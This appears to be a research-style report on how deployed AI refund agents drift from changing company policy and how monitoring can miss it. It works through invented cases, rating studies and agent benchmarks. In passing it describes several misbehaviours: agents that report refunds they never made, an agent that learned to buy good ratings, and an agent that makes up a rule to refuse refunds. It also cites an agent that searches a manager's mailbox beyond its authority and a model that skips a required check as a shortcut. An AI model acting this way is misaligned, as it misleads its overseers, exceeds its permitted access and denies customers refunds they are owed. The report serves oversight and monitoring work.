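# Slow behavioural drift in deployed AI agents: how decisions that break policy go unnoticed after launch

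## What a refund agent decides and what it means for it to drift

An agent is an AI model that reads a case, looks things up and takes actions without a person approving each step. A refund agent decides customers' refund requests and carries out its decisions. Its core is a large language model, a program that reads and writes ordinary language. The company connects the model to its order records and payment system, gives it the refund rules in writing, and lets it deal with customers directly. The policy is the set of business rules in force on a given day that determine which requests the agent should grant.

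Drift is a growing gap, over weeks or months, between what an agent decides and what the current policy requires. It can arise from a change in either. Testing agents before launch is now common, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, notes that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings and lists tracking drift among the reasons to keep measuring after launch. Drift matters more for an agent than for software that only advises. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts coding assistants, whose output a person reviews before it takes effect, with customer-service agents, whose output is the final action.

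### From request to payment

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, publishes a worked refund example for its agent, Fin. A customer reports a damaged item. The agent asks for the order number or an email address and fetches the order's items, dates and shipping status from the shop's system. Code then checks whether the order is within the return window, which is 30 days in the example. If it is, the agent asks the customer to describe or photograph the damage. If the damage looks real and the refund is below a set amount, say $100, the agent pays it through the payment processor Stripe. If the refund is above that amount, the agent gathers the facts and passes the case to a human. Finally, it tells the customer the outcome and when to expect the money.

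In this example, Intercom's customers write the procedure into the agent beforehand. Other agents must search the company's documents for the rule that applies before they look up the order and decide.

Each case leaves a log: the messages, the lookups, the payment instruction and the payment system's reply. The reply is more reliable than the agent's account. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a working service agent at a food-delivery platform that looks up orders and pays refunds in seven regions. When they test it in simulation, they confirm a refund from the final state of the order system and disregard the agent's description, since an agent can report an action it never performed. But even a perfect log shows only what the agent did, so someone has to check the rules to determine whether the policy allowed it.

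### Where the policy lives

The rules reach the agent's decision from up to four places, and each can go out of date without the others.

The simplest place to put the refund policy is in the agent's instructions, the text that the model receives with every request. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this arrangement. It simulates a shop with 1,000 orders, a written policy, and tools for reading and changing the order database. The policy includes rules such as "a customer may return or exchange a delivered order only once". If the company changes a rule and nobody edits the instructions, the agent keeps following the old rule.

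Searchable documents are messier because a search can return outdated text as well as current rules. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) simulates an airline whose 10,398 documents and team chats contain just 21 governing rules at the start. The collection also includes outdated drafts and rules that the company has since replaced. Devanathan and colleagues call the replaced text itself a "stale rule". In this report, a stale rule is a replaced rule that the agent still applies, because that is the case that costs money.

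Agent memory consists of notes or past cases that the agent stores and rereads when handling later requests. The agent may treat a remembered case as if it were a rule. Memory is probably the hardest copy of the policy to keep current, because nobody at the company wrote it, so nobody has it on a list of things to update.

The company puts a rule in program code when it does not want to rely on the model to interpret it. In the *τ-bench* shop, a tool rejects any payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text. In the companion airline test, baggage allowances depend on membership and cabin class, and the agent has to enter how many bags the customer pays for. The model cannot misread a rule in code, but the rule can become outdated. If the company shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, a check written for the old window will keep enforcing 30 days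 until someone updates it.

Jiang and colleagues write the agent's operating context as c = (s, w, p), where s is the written procedure, w the available tools and p the prompt, and they define the correct action relative to all three. At their company, the business owners revise these parts on their own schedule, including while the model is serving customers. These revisions don't change the model's parameters, so it can get the new rule only from its input.

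### The starting numbers

One invented refund agent will serve as the running example. It receives 2,000 requests a week, and 70% of them are eligible under the policy. It grants 95% of the eligible requests and 5% of the ineligible ones. The average refund is $40. In an ordinary week that gives:

| | Agent grants | Agent refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible requests | 1,330 | 70 | 1,400 |
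| Ineligible requests | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 1,360 | 640 | 2,000 |

The approval rate, sometimes called the acceptance rate, is the share of all requests that the agent grants. Here it is 1,360 of 2,000, or 68%. Anyone can read this figure off the payment records.

A wrongful approval is a request that the agent grants although the current policy requires refusal. There are 30 a week, or 1.5% of all requests, and they cost the company $1,200. A wrongful refusal is a request that the agent refuses although the current policy requires approval. There are 70 a week. Decision quality is the share of decisions that match the policy in force on the day of the decision. Here it is 1,900 of 2,000, or 95%. It can't be calculated from payment records alone, because they don't show which requests were eligible.

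This definition covers only outcomes. An agent that pays the right refund without first getting the customer's confirmation may break the policy's procedure and still leave the order database correct, a limitation that Yao and colleagues acknowledge in their own scoring. Whether a decision is correct also depends on its date. If the company cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, a refund granted before the change for a 20-day-old order remains correct, but the same refund granted afterwards is a wrongful approval. Jiang and colleagues likewise judge each failure against the policy in force when it occurred.

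The 20-day-old order is a changed-rule case, a request that gets a different decision under the old and new versions of a rule. A 5-day-old order is not, because it gets a refund under both. An agent that still applies the old rule therefore gets changed-rule cases wrong but handles other requests as well as before.

### Four sources of drift

The most obvious source of drift is that the rules change and the agent does not. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, call this the "static agent dilemma": deployment freezes the agent's behaviour while the business around it carries on. Devanathan and colleagues distinguish several kinds of rule change: a company can change a value or the responsible team, add a rule for a new situation, withdraw a clause, or rename a label. For refunds, the direction of the change matters as much as the kind. An agent that missed the change wrongly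 approves refunds if the company tightened the rule, and wrongly refuses them if the company loosened it.

The agent itself can also change, through memory or feedback, while the policy stays the same. *MemEvoBench (2026)*, a set of tests for harmful changes in agent memory, includes a customer-service agent that remembers granting full refunds for lost parcels and starts granting them for parcels the customer signed for. Another agent treats past small refunds as a general way to save time on minor disputes. An agent can also become too strict. In one scenario, a user passes on a forum's claim that customers who return many goods are always trying to get free items, and the agent turns it into a standing rule to decline refund-only requests from any account with a return rate above 15%. Feedback means any process that adjusts the agent in response to ratings, corrections or past failures.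 Some of these adjustments are deliberate, as when Jiang and colleagues retrained their model on its confirmed mistakes five times in under three months, with tests and a human sign-off before each release.

A third party may make the change instead, since many companies rent their model from a supplier. Jiang and colleagues cite limited control over a rented model's behaviour and update schedule as one reason for building their own. *Agentic drift*, an undated article for IBM by the consultant Mirza, describes a hypothetical agent that plans fibre-optic routes. After a model update, it learns a shortcut and stops checking that two routes are truly separate. A refund agent might similarly stop asking for the photograph. Because nobody at the company has changed a rule or a prompt, the people who maintain those would have no particular reason to check the agent. Participants in the NIST workshops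 told Rao and colleagues that adapting to rapid vendor releases was itself difficult.

Finally, the mix of requests can change. Suppose the eligible share in the running example falls from 70% to 60%, perhaps because word has spread that the shop is generous. The agent now sees 800 ineligible requests a week and still grants 5% of them, so it makes 40 wrongful approvals instead of 30. Its decision quality is still 95% because it happens to have the same error rate on eligible and ineligible requests. If those rates differed, or if requests of a kind it handles badly surged, decision quality would change too. Neither the agent nor the policy has changed here, so one could reasonably refuse to call it drift. It belongs on the list because wrong payments still increase, and an operator who sees the increase cannot immediately tell which of the four causes is responsible.

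Jiang and colleagues sort every confirmed failure by cause before retraining, because a model that learns from failures caused by a faulty procedure or tool may learn to compensate for the fault. The better repair in those cases is to fix the procedure or tool itself.

### Drift and errors from the first day

The invented agent makes 100 wrong decisions in its first week. If it still makes about 100 a week a year later, it has been wrong 5% of the time all along and has not drifted.

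Real agents have errors of this sort from the start. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models through simulated customer-service tasks and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation, with no change to the rules or the model. Omran and colleagues similarly distinguish "drift and rule evolution" from edge cases that the agent has never met, and from systematic misinterpretation, where the agent misapplies a rule to a whole category of cases. An agent that has always read "30 days from delivery" as "30 days from purchase" may have a serious problem, but the problem is as large in week one as in week fifty. A good test before launch could find that misreading, but it couldn't find a conflict with a rule that the company hadn't yet written.

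Drift is also different from chance variation. Rabanser and colleagues repeated each task five times, with the models' random sampling turned off where the supplier allowed it, and the same agent still succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A week with 36 wrongful approvals instead of 30 may therefore be due to chance alone.

### Other meanings of "drift"

Rao and colleagues describe the common terminology for monitoring AI systems as nascent, and "drift" is an example. Several recent papers use it for something that happens within a single task. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that an agent exceeds its authority while pursuing the user's goal, as when an agent asked to draft an email searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*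 (2026) locates drift at the step in a run after which the agent's actions no longer match any faithful way of doing the task.

In this report, "drift" always means change over weeks or months. Other papers use the word for changes within a long session. *Drift No More? (2025)* studies "context drift", the slow loss of intent over one conversation, and *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents (2025)* studies agents that stray from an assigned goal as their working text grows. *Inherited Goal Drift (2026)* follows up with newer models, which can start to stray when given the records of weaker agents. *Agent Drift (2026)* sounds closest to this report's subject, but its classification is based on 342 projected cases, not on observed deployments. Effects within one session can contribute to slow change, for instance when an agent stores what it did and reads it again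 later, but the two are not the same. An agent can also overstep its authority on its first day, without having drifted.

The older term is "concept drift", from machine learning. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, consider a program that predicts an answer y from an input X, and say that concept drift has occurred between two times when the joint probability of inputs and answers differs:

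p₀(X, y) ≠ p₁(X, y)

For refunds, X is the request together with the order data, and y is the correct decision under the policy. A rule change alters p(y | X), the correct decision for a given request, which Gama and colleagues call real concept drift. A change in the mix of requests alters p(X), which they call virtual drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift (2023)* notes that some authors say "data drift" instead. The change can be sudden, as when a new return window takes effect at midnight, or it can build up slowly. Old conditions can also come back, as a holiday returns rule might every December.

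The older theory only partly fits the refund agent. It covers changes in the world around a predictor, such as new rules and new kinds of request, but not changes in the agent itself, such as when it rewrites its own memory or a supplier swaps the model. In those cases the decisions can change while p(X, y) stays the same. The theory also generally assumes that change is unexpected, whereas a company that rewrites its refund policy knows the date and the wording in advance. However, the theory's finding that real concept drift need not show in the inputs still applies in full. The same customers can send the same requests about the same orders, and only someone who knows the new correct answers can tell that the agent is now giving wrong ones.

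## How a steady approval rate can hide a growing number of wrong refunds

The approval rate is the easiest figure to watch on a refund agent, but it can stay level while the number of wrong refunds grows more than tenfold. Teams that run automated decision systems do rely on figures like it. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops and technology firms. In six of the seven, teams mainly monitored summary figures of their model's outputs, such as the share of positive predictions. Their systems were predictive models, not agents, but an approval rate is the same kind of figure.

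### One observed number and three unknowns

Every approval is either correct or wrongful, so the approval rate is the sum of two parts:

approval rate = (eligible share × share of eligible requests granted) + (ineligible share × share of ineligible requests granted)

Write a for the approval rate, e for the eligible share, g for the share of eligible requests granted and b for the share of ineligible requests granted. Then

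a = e·g + (1 − e)·b

In the running example this is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68.

The company can get only the approval rate, a, from its payment records, and it cannot solve one equation for three unknowns, e, g and b. An agent that ignored the policy and approved 68% of requests at random would have the same approval rate, but it would make 408 wrongful approvals a week instead of 30.

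Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, one that some healthy people test positive on and some sick people test negative on. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard correction, which dates from 1978. For the refund agent, it is e = (a − b) / (g − b), or (0.68 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.70. It works only if someone has measured g and b separately and well. In the paper's worked example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the study that measured the test's errors included only 32 people without HIV.

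The measured error rates must also still apply to the people under study. A company might have measured g and b in a test before launch, but drift changes them.

### Case A: the rules tighten and the agent keeps the old ones

Suppose the company tightens its refund policy at the start of each month for six months. Each change makes another 3% of all requests ineligible, but nobody updates the agent, so it keeps granting 95% of these requests, as it did before. Each change therefore turns 57 correct approvals a week into wrong ones (2,000 × 3% × 95%).

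| Month | Eligible share | Approval rate | Wrongful approvals a week | Wrongful refusals a week | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 68% | 30 | 70 | 95.0% |
| 1 | 67% | 68% | 87 | 67 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% | 144 | 64 | 89.6% |
| 3 | 61% | 68% | 201 | 61 | 86.9% |
| 4 | 58% | 68% | 258 | 58 | 84.2% |
| 5 | 55% | 68% | 315 | 55 | 81.5% |
| 6 | 52% | 68% | 372 | 52 | 78.8% |

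By the sixth month, wrongful approvals make up 18.6% of requests and 27% of approvals, and cost about $14,900 a week. If each month has four weeks, the extra wrongful approvals over 24 weeks total 57 × 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 4,788 and cost about $191,500.

The approval rate stays level because it depends only on which requests arrive and what the agent does with them. A rule change that never reaches the agent affects neither, but it moves some requests, and the agent's decisions on them, from the eligible group to the ineligible group. In the identity, the eligible share e falls from 0.70 to 0.52, while b, the approval rate for ineligible requests, rises from 0.05 to about 0.39, so the overall approval rate stays the same. If the company put its launch-test error rates into the epidemiologists' formula, it would still calculate that 70% of requests were eligible, rather than 52%.

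This assumes that customers keep sending the same requests. If the company publicises the new rules, some people will stop asking for refunds they no longer qualify for. If everyone stopped making those requests, the approval rate would fall to about 62%, and the stale rules would do no harm.

Improper payments by the US government are a loose parallel. GAO's *Improper Payments*, a report from the US Congress's audit office, puts them at about $186 billion for fiscal year 2025, including $153 billion in overpayments. The estimate for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, rose by $6.3 billion to $37.4 billion. The health department attributed the rise to more errors in rechecking eligibility and screening providers as it phased out the looser pandemic rules. Those errors came from people and agencies struggling to apply stricter rules, whereas the agent in Case A doesn't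 apply the new rules at all.

### Case B: the rules stand still and the agent grows lenient

In Case B the policy does not change, but the agent grows more lenient. Its approval rate climbs by 0.3 percentage points a week, which means six more approvals each week than the week before. If all of these go to ineligible requests, b rises by one point a week, from 5% to 29% after 24 weeks. The approval rate is then 75.2%, and the agent makes 174 wrongful approvals a week. Over the 24 weeks, wrongful approvals above the starting level total 1,800, or $72,000.

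This loss is well under half the loss in Case A, but it is the one that can show up in a chart of the approval rate. Even so, the rise takes time to notice because chance alone typically moves the weekly rate by about one point.

The approval rate could also have risen without any change in the agent. If the eligible share had risen from 70% to 78%, perhaps because a supplier shipped a faulty batch, the approval rate would be the same 75.2%, but the agent would be making only 22 wrongful approvals a week. A company that saw the rise would still have to examine individual decisions to find out whether it had a problem.

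### Case C: two changes that cancel

In Case C, the eligible share falls to 64%, and the agent grants 20% of ineligible requests, up from 5%. The approval rate is again 68% (0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.608 + 0.072 = 0.68). Wrongful approvals are now 7.2% of requests, or 144 a week, and cost $5,760.

Fraud could cause both changes at once. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes buyers who use AI to fake photographs of damaged goods and claim a refund without returning the item. A court in Hunan convicted a man who had used fake pictures of rotten durian and other expensive fruit to get more than 100 refunds, and had then resold the undamaged fruit. Such claims lower the share of requests that are eligible. They also raise the share of ineligible requests that are granted, because a convincing fake passes the check that used to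 stop people with no evidence.

An exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but the approval rate can mislead the company without one. If b rose to 15% instead of 20%, the approval rate would be 66.2%, and if it rose to 25%, the rate would be 69.8%. Neither figure would stand out on a dashboard.

Case C also shows a limit of audits. Its eligible share, wrongful approvals, wrongful refusals and decision quality all match those in month two of Case A. An auditor who counted only correct and incorrect decisions could not tell an agent with two stale rules from one fooled by fake photographs. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to look at which requests the agent got wrong. In Case A, the new errors are all changed-rule cases.

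### Why complaints and ratings do not correct it

A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may write again, leave a bad review or dispute the charge with the bank, but one who wrongly receives a refund has no reason to complain. Li Ran, who sells clothes online, told 肖 that refusing a refund can bring bad reviews and complaints, which lower her shop's rating and visibility. When she refused a buyer whose photograph she believed to be fake, the platform paid the buyer anyway.

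Complaints therefore push an operator towards paying refunds, and in Case A they would give no warning that wrong refunds were increasing. The agent refuses 640 requests a week throughout, so the number of disappointed customers stays the same, and the number with good grounds for complaint falls from 70 to 52.

Satisfaction scores can be even more misleading. Suppose 90% of customers who get a refund are satisfied, compared with 40% of those who don't. With an approval rate of 68%, the overall score is 74%, and in Case A it stays there for six months. An agent that had adopted each new rule would be granting only 51.8% of requests by the end, and its score would be 66%. A manager comparing the two agents by satisfaction score would prefer the one with the stale rules. In Case B the score climbs to almost 78% as the agent gives away more money.

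Those percentages are invented, but research on medical ratings gives some idea of whether the assumption behind them is reasonable. Patients often want antibiotics for infections that are usually caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't treat. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* examined online visits for upper respiratory infections and found higher odds of a five-star rating when the patient received a prescription, whether for an antibiotic or another drug. But *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of patients with acute cough in several countries, found no general difference in satisfaction between those who got antibiotics and those who didn't. Only patients who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied without them, with odds of satisfaction about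 60% lower. These patients are probably the better comparison for refunds, because everyone who asks for a refund hopes to get it.

Efficiency measures can also hide wrong refunds. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) counts its example customer-support agent as successful if it resolves the case with no hand-off to a human and no repeat contact within seven days. A customer who receives a wrong refund is unlikely to ask for a human or come back. Refusals are more likely to lead to arguments, so an agent that approves refunds more readily should close cases faster.

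Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Case A doesn't depend on this, since nobody there is trying to improve any figure. The law matters when a company adjusts its agent to raise satisfaction or reduce hand-offs. Paying refunds is an easy way to achieve both, so the adjustment can unintentionally favour wrongful approvals. In one experiment, described later, an agent learned to buy good ratings.

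A team can start to treat the approval rate as a target. Leest and colleagues found that business staff sometimes judge a system by whether it maintains a desired rate of actions, while data scientists judge it by whether its predictions match the population. Suppose a refund team regards 68% as normal. The share of eligible requests then falls to 64%, and an unchanged agent's approval rate correctly drops to 62.6%. The team thinks the agent has become too strict and loosens its instructions until the rate returns to 68%. If the agent still grants 95% of eligible requests, it must now be granting 20% of ineligible ones, which is Case C. The extra wrong refunds offset the drop in eligible requests because the team adjusted the agent to keep the rate steady.

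### Losses that look like ordinary spending

In Case A, the finance department could miss the $191,500 loss because total refund spending is $54,400 a week both before the first rule change and after the last. Within that total, wrongful refunds grow from $1,200 to about $14,900 a week. The loss would show up only against a budget that had allowed for the new rules, under which spending should have fallen to about $41,400 a week.

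In Case B, weekly spending does rise, by $240 each week, but sales volumes, product faults and holiday returns also affect the total. Participants in two of the sessions held by Leest and colleagues said feedback arrived too late to check their models in a reasonable time. It was also hard to attribute a change in a business figure to a change in a model when the effect was small and everything else was changing too.

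### Outcomes seen for only some decisions

A company that tries to measure decision quality from the cases it happens to review starts with biased evidence. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the general difficulty using bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person. The outcome is missing for detained defendants, who are not a random sample of all defendants. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that one is trying to improve.

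The company reviews a refused refund when the customer objects but seldom reviews an approved one, so most of the cases it reviews are refusals. Even if reviewers judge every case correctly, the error rate they calculate contains almost no information about wrongful approvals.

Statistical methods can fill in missing outcomes under certain conditions, but a refund agent usually doesn't meet them. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method that uses differences between human decision-makers. Lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would have detained, so their records supply some of the missing outcomes. A company whose single agent decides every request has no such differences to use. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome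 is observed must be unrelated to what the outcome is, and every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed. Complaints are likely to violate the first assumption, since an honest customer and a fraudster with identical records may not be equally likely to object to a refusal. The second assumption also fails if nobody reviews approvals.

Schultzberg finds a related problem in how companies release changes to their agents. Some teams test a change offline and, if it scores well enough, release it without a live experiment. They then see real outcomes only for the changes they were unsure about. If high offline scores stopped leading to resolved cases, the results of the remaining experiments could stay the same. He concludes that this drift is undetectable without audits, and recommends running live experiments on a random fraction of the approved changes.

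A court cannot learn how a detained defendant would have behaved on release, but the refund company can have a reviewer decide almost any past refund again from the order data and the policy. The correct decisions are unknown only because nobody has spent the time to work them out. Auditing a random sample that includes approvals would provide them for the sampled cases. Review can still fail, for example when a fake photograph also fools the reviewer, or when a case is of a new kind for which, as Omran and colleagues point out, no reference answer may exist.

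Such an audit of past refunds also doesn't require withholding help from anyone. Some teams in the focus groups would have had to withhold their model's help from some people to see what would happen without it, but regulation or business risk prevented this.

### The mirror case: the rules loosen

In the reverse of Case A, the company loosens its policy six times, each change makes another 3% of requests eligible, and the agent keeps applying the old rules. The eligible share rises from 70% to 88%, but the agent still refuses 95% of the newly eligible requests. Its approval rate stays at 68%, while wrongful refusals grow from 70 to 412 a week and wrongful approvals fall from 30 to 12. Decision quality ends at 78.8%, as in Case A, but here customers bear the loss, missing out on about $16,500 a week in refunds they are due under the policy.

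Complaints are more likely to reveal this, since nearly six times as many people have good grounds for one. But the total number of refusals is still 640, so complaints will increase only if customers know that the rules have changed in their favour. People often accept a refusal even when they have much more at stake. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy organisation KFF, counts about 85 million claims that US health insurers denied for treatment by providers in their networks. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers upheld 66% of those they reconsidered. Many of the denials may have been correct, and complaining to a shop is easier than appealing to an insurer, so the appeal rate doesn't apply directly to refunds. But if only 1% of the wrongly refused customers in the mirror case complained, the company would hear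 from about four a week. The finance department would have little reason to investigate, because the agent is spending less than the policy allows.

### When the approval rate is informative

The approval rate shifts when the agent's behaviour or the mix of requests changes, unless the changes offset each other. From the starting numbers, with everything else fixed, a one-point fall in the eligible share lowers the rate by 0.9 points. A one-point rise in the share of eligible requests granted raises it by 0.7 points, and a one-point rise in the share of ineligible requests granted raises it by only 0.3. The rate is therefore least sensitive to wrongful approvals, the error that costs the company money. If these doubled from 30 to 60 a week, the rate would rise by 1.5 points.

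Large, sudden faults do show up in the approval rate. If a broken order lookup made the agent refuse half of the eligible requests, the rate would drop to about 36%, an obvious change. One team interviewed by Leest and colleagues expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive, and took a jump to 20% as a clear sign that something was wrong with either the population or the model. The team could draw that conclusion because it had good reason to expect a stable rate.

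A steady approval rate can be a warning if the company knows the rate should have changed. Each tightening in Case A should lower the rate by 2.7 points, because the agent should grant 5% of the affected requests instead of 95%. After six changes the rate should be 51.8%, so a rate of 68% is strong evidence that the agent has missed the changes. To make this comparison, someone must estimate in advance how many requests each new rule affects, for example by applying it to last month's cases.

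An agent that still follows an old rule is much easier to detect by looking only at the requests the rule change affects. Suppose a new rule restricts refunds on orders between 15 and 30 days old, and 60 such requests arrive each week. An updated agent should grant about three of them, while an agent with the old rule would grant 57. This comparison is possible only when order records identify the affected requests, as they do when a rule depends on an order's age but not when it depends on whether damage is genuine.

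When a company changes several rules, comparing only the overall approval rate with its expected value can fail to reveal wrong decisions. Suppose the company tightens three rules and loosens three others, each affecting a different 3% of requests. An agent that adopted all six changes would approve 68% of requests, and so would an agent that missed them all. But the agent that missed them would wrongly approve 192 requests and wrongly refuse 232 every week.

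## Experiments in which the rules change and the agent must keep up

In Case A, the company changed its rules six times and nobody updated the agent. Most companies would at least try, so it matters how much goes wrong when they do. The best-known tests of customer-service agents don't measure this, because their policies never change. The τ-bench shop described earlier has one written policy, and its successor, τ²-bench, has one per business. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorts the τ²-bench tasks into those where the agent must refuse a forbidden change and those where it must carry out a permitted one. GPT 5.4, working without extra safeguards, succeeded on 87% of attempts at the airline refusal tasks and 43% of attempts at the others. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses the same benchmark, partly because so many of its tasks call for a refusal. Such scores measure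 wrongful approvals and refusals on the day of the test, so even a high score is little evidence about drift.

### A support agent updated through six stages

Devanathan and colleagues built *Context2Agent Bench*, the source of the simulated airline mentioned earlier, to test whether an agent can be kept up to date. An AI coding agent, the builder, reads a company's documents, team chats and a description of its ticketing system, and uses them to create a support agent. The support agent then handles customers' tickets using only what the builder stored in it.

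Five rounds of changes follow the first build. In each round, the researchers add documents and chats, edit some existing pages and archive others, and the builder must update its own agent without a list of the changes. At the airline, each round alters three to nine rules, and the total grows from 21 to 32.

The benchmark has 668 tickets, divided among the airline, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and a set of experiments with deliberately flawed documents. Seven builder models produced 50 runs and 15,571 conversations with simulated customers. Some customers answer every question clearly, while others hold back details, demand a manager, or get a fact wrong and correct it in the next message.

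A program scores each ticket by checking the state of the ticketing system after the conversation. The ticket passes only if the agent filled in every field correctly, took every required action and took no forbidden one. Many tickets come in pairs that open with the same message but have different facts and different correct outcomes, so an agent that always gives the same answer fails at least one ticket in each pair. A language model helps explain the failures but does not affect the scores.

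This is a stricter standard than decision quality. One agent failed a ticket at the last stage for filing it under the wrong category, so a pass rate of 50% doesn't mean that half the payments were wrong.

After each update, the researchers sort the benchmark's tickets into three groups. A new-rule ticket concerns a situation that the company previously had no rule for, such as a child travelling alone. An unchanged-rule ticket tests whether the update broke something that used to work. A changed-rule ticket tests whether the agent applies the new threshold or action instead of the old one.

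### Raw documents and rewritten notes

At the airline, the researchers chose how each agent stored its knowledge. In two designs, the agent searched the original documents with a search index or ordinary file-search commands. In the other four, the builder first rewrote the documents as linked notes, as instructions and workflows, or as a graph of connected facts. The table gives the share of tickets that passed, pooled over six builder models.

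| Design | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Notes, file search | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Instructions and workflows | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Notes, search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Raw documents, file search | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Raw documents, search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

Devanathan and colleagues emphasise the difference between new and changed rules. It is 11 to 13 points for agents that read raw documents and 3 to 7 points for agents that work from rewritten material. (The table's figures are rounded.)

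New-rule tickets may be easier, though, since most designs also did worse on unchanged rules than on new ones. Comparing changed rules with unchanged ones is probably fairer. Both raw-document designs score 7 points lower on changed rules, while the rewritten designs range from 5 points lower to 2 points higher. This comparison is still imperfect because the two groups contain different tickets.

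By the sixth month of Case A, the rule changes affect 360 requests a week, and the agent that nobody updates makes 342 more wrongful approvals a week than it did at the start. If the company had updated the agent each time, and its error rate on those 360 requests had still ended up 7 points higher, it would make about 25 extra wrong decisions a week. This suggests that an imperfect update does far less damage than no update, though the 25 is only an illustration because the 7-point figure comes from airline tickets, not refund requests.

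Every policy change in the benchmark automatically triggers an update, which makes the task easier than in real life, where a company has to remember to do it. But the airline builders were not allowed to compare the documents with earlier copies, which made their task harder than that of a company that knows which of its refund rules it rewrote.

Updates can also fail because of simple mistakes. At the AI company, Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked for changes by checking when each file was last modified. It missed the newly added files, and its agent's pass rate dropped sharply. A human maintainer could easily make the same mistake.

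Devanathan and colleagues ran each combination of builder and design only once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between repeats. Every support agent and simulated customer ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This isolates the effect of the builder's work, but a stronger or weaker model might handle old documents differently.

### What old versions do to an agent

The researchers attribute the gap to the raw documents, which keep the old rule beside the new one, so a search can return either. When a builder rewrites its notes, it overwrites the old rule, so the agent can no longer find it.

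A few outdated versions of rules seem to do little harm, but problems start when they accumulate. On one ticket about a hotel refund, agents that held three or four outdated versions passed all 14 attempts. Among airline tickets for which the agent held every rule it needed, the pass rate fell from about seven in ten to about one in three once the agent also held six or more outdated versions. A shop that tightened its return rule six times in six months, as in Case A, would have six outdated versions if it kept every old page.

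However, this is a correlation. Tickets whose rules have changed many times may be more complicated, and Devanathan and colleagues acknowledge that an outdated rule in an agent's files did not necessarily cause its mistake.

One ticket followed through all six stages gives some reason for doubt. A passenger's vegetarian meal was missing and the flight landed over four hours late. The policy grants a credit for each. The delay credit rose from $150 to $175 at the third stage, and the meal credit later went from $50 to $60. These changes barely affected the results. Agents with rewritten material passed 12 of 24 attempts at the first stage and between 9 and 11 afterwards, while agents with the raw documents passed 2 of 12 at first and between 2 and 5 afterwards.

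No agent paid the old $150 after the increase, in 288 attempts at this ticket and one other. One raw-document agent paid $200, a figure from a draft that the researchers had planted as a decoy, and others left out the meal credit. So at least some of the gap on changed rules may come from agents getting lost among many documents rather than applying the old rule.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) isolates the effect of an outdated document. The researchers collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. They asked each model the questions without any document, kept those it answered correctly, and then gave it a genuine but outdated document. Llama models abandoned 30% of their correct answers and Qwen models 37%. When the instructions told the models to follow the document, these figures rose to 66%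 and 75%. GPT-5.5, a more recent model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated document.

A refund agent is in a weaker position than these models, which had learned the right answer in training but still switched to a wrong one. No model learns a particular shop's current return window in training, so if the agent's search finds only the old page, the agent has no evidence that the page is out of date.

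An expiry date is much more useful to an agent than a publication date. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, from a day when the guidance still applied to a day when it no longer did. The models adjusted their answers only modestly. Once the prompt stated explicitly when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

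Deleting the old page doesn't always solve the problem, because an old rule may still apply to earlier events. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expired insurance policy that still covers an incident from before it expired. The benchmark reconstructs the work of a large payments company and includes both current and historical guidance, each with its period of validity. A shop that cuts its return window from 30 days to 14 might let earlier buyers keep the 30 days. An agent that had lost the old rule would then wrongly refuse some of their returns.

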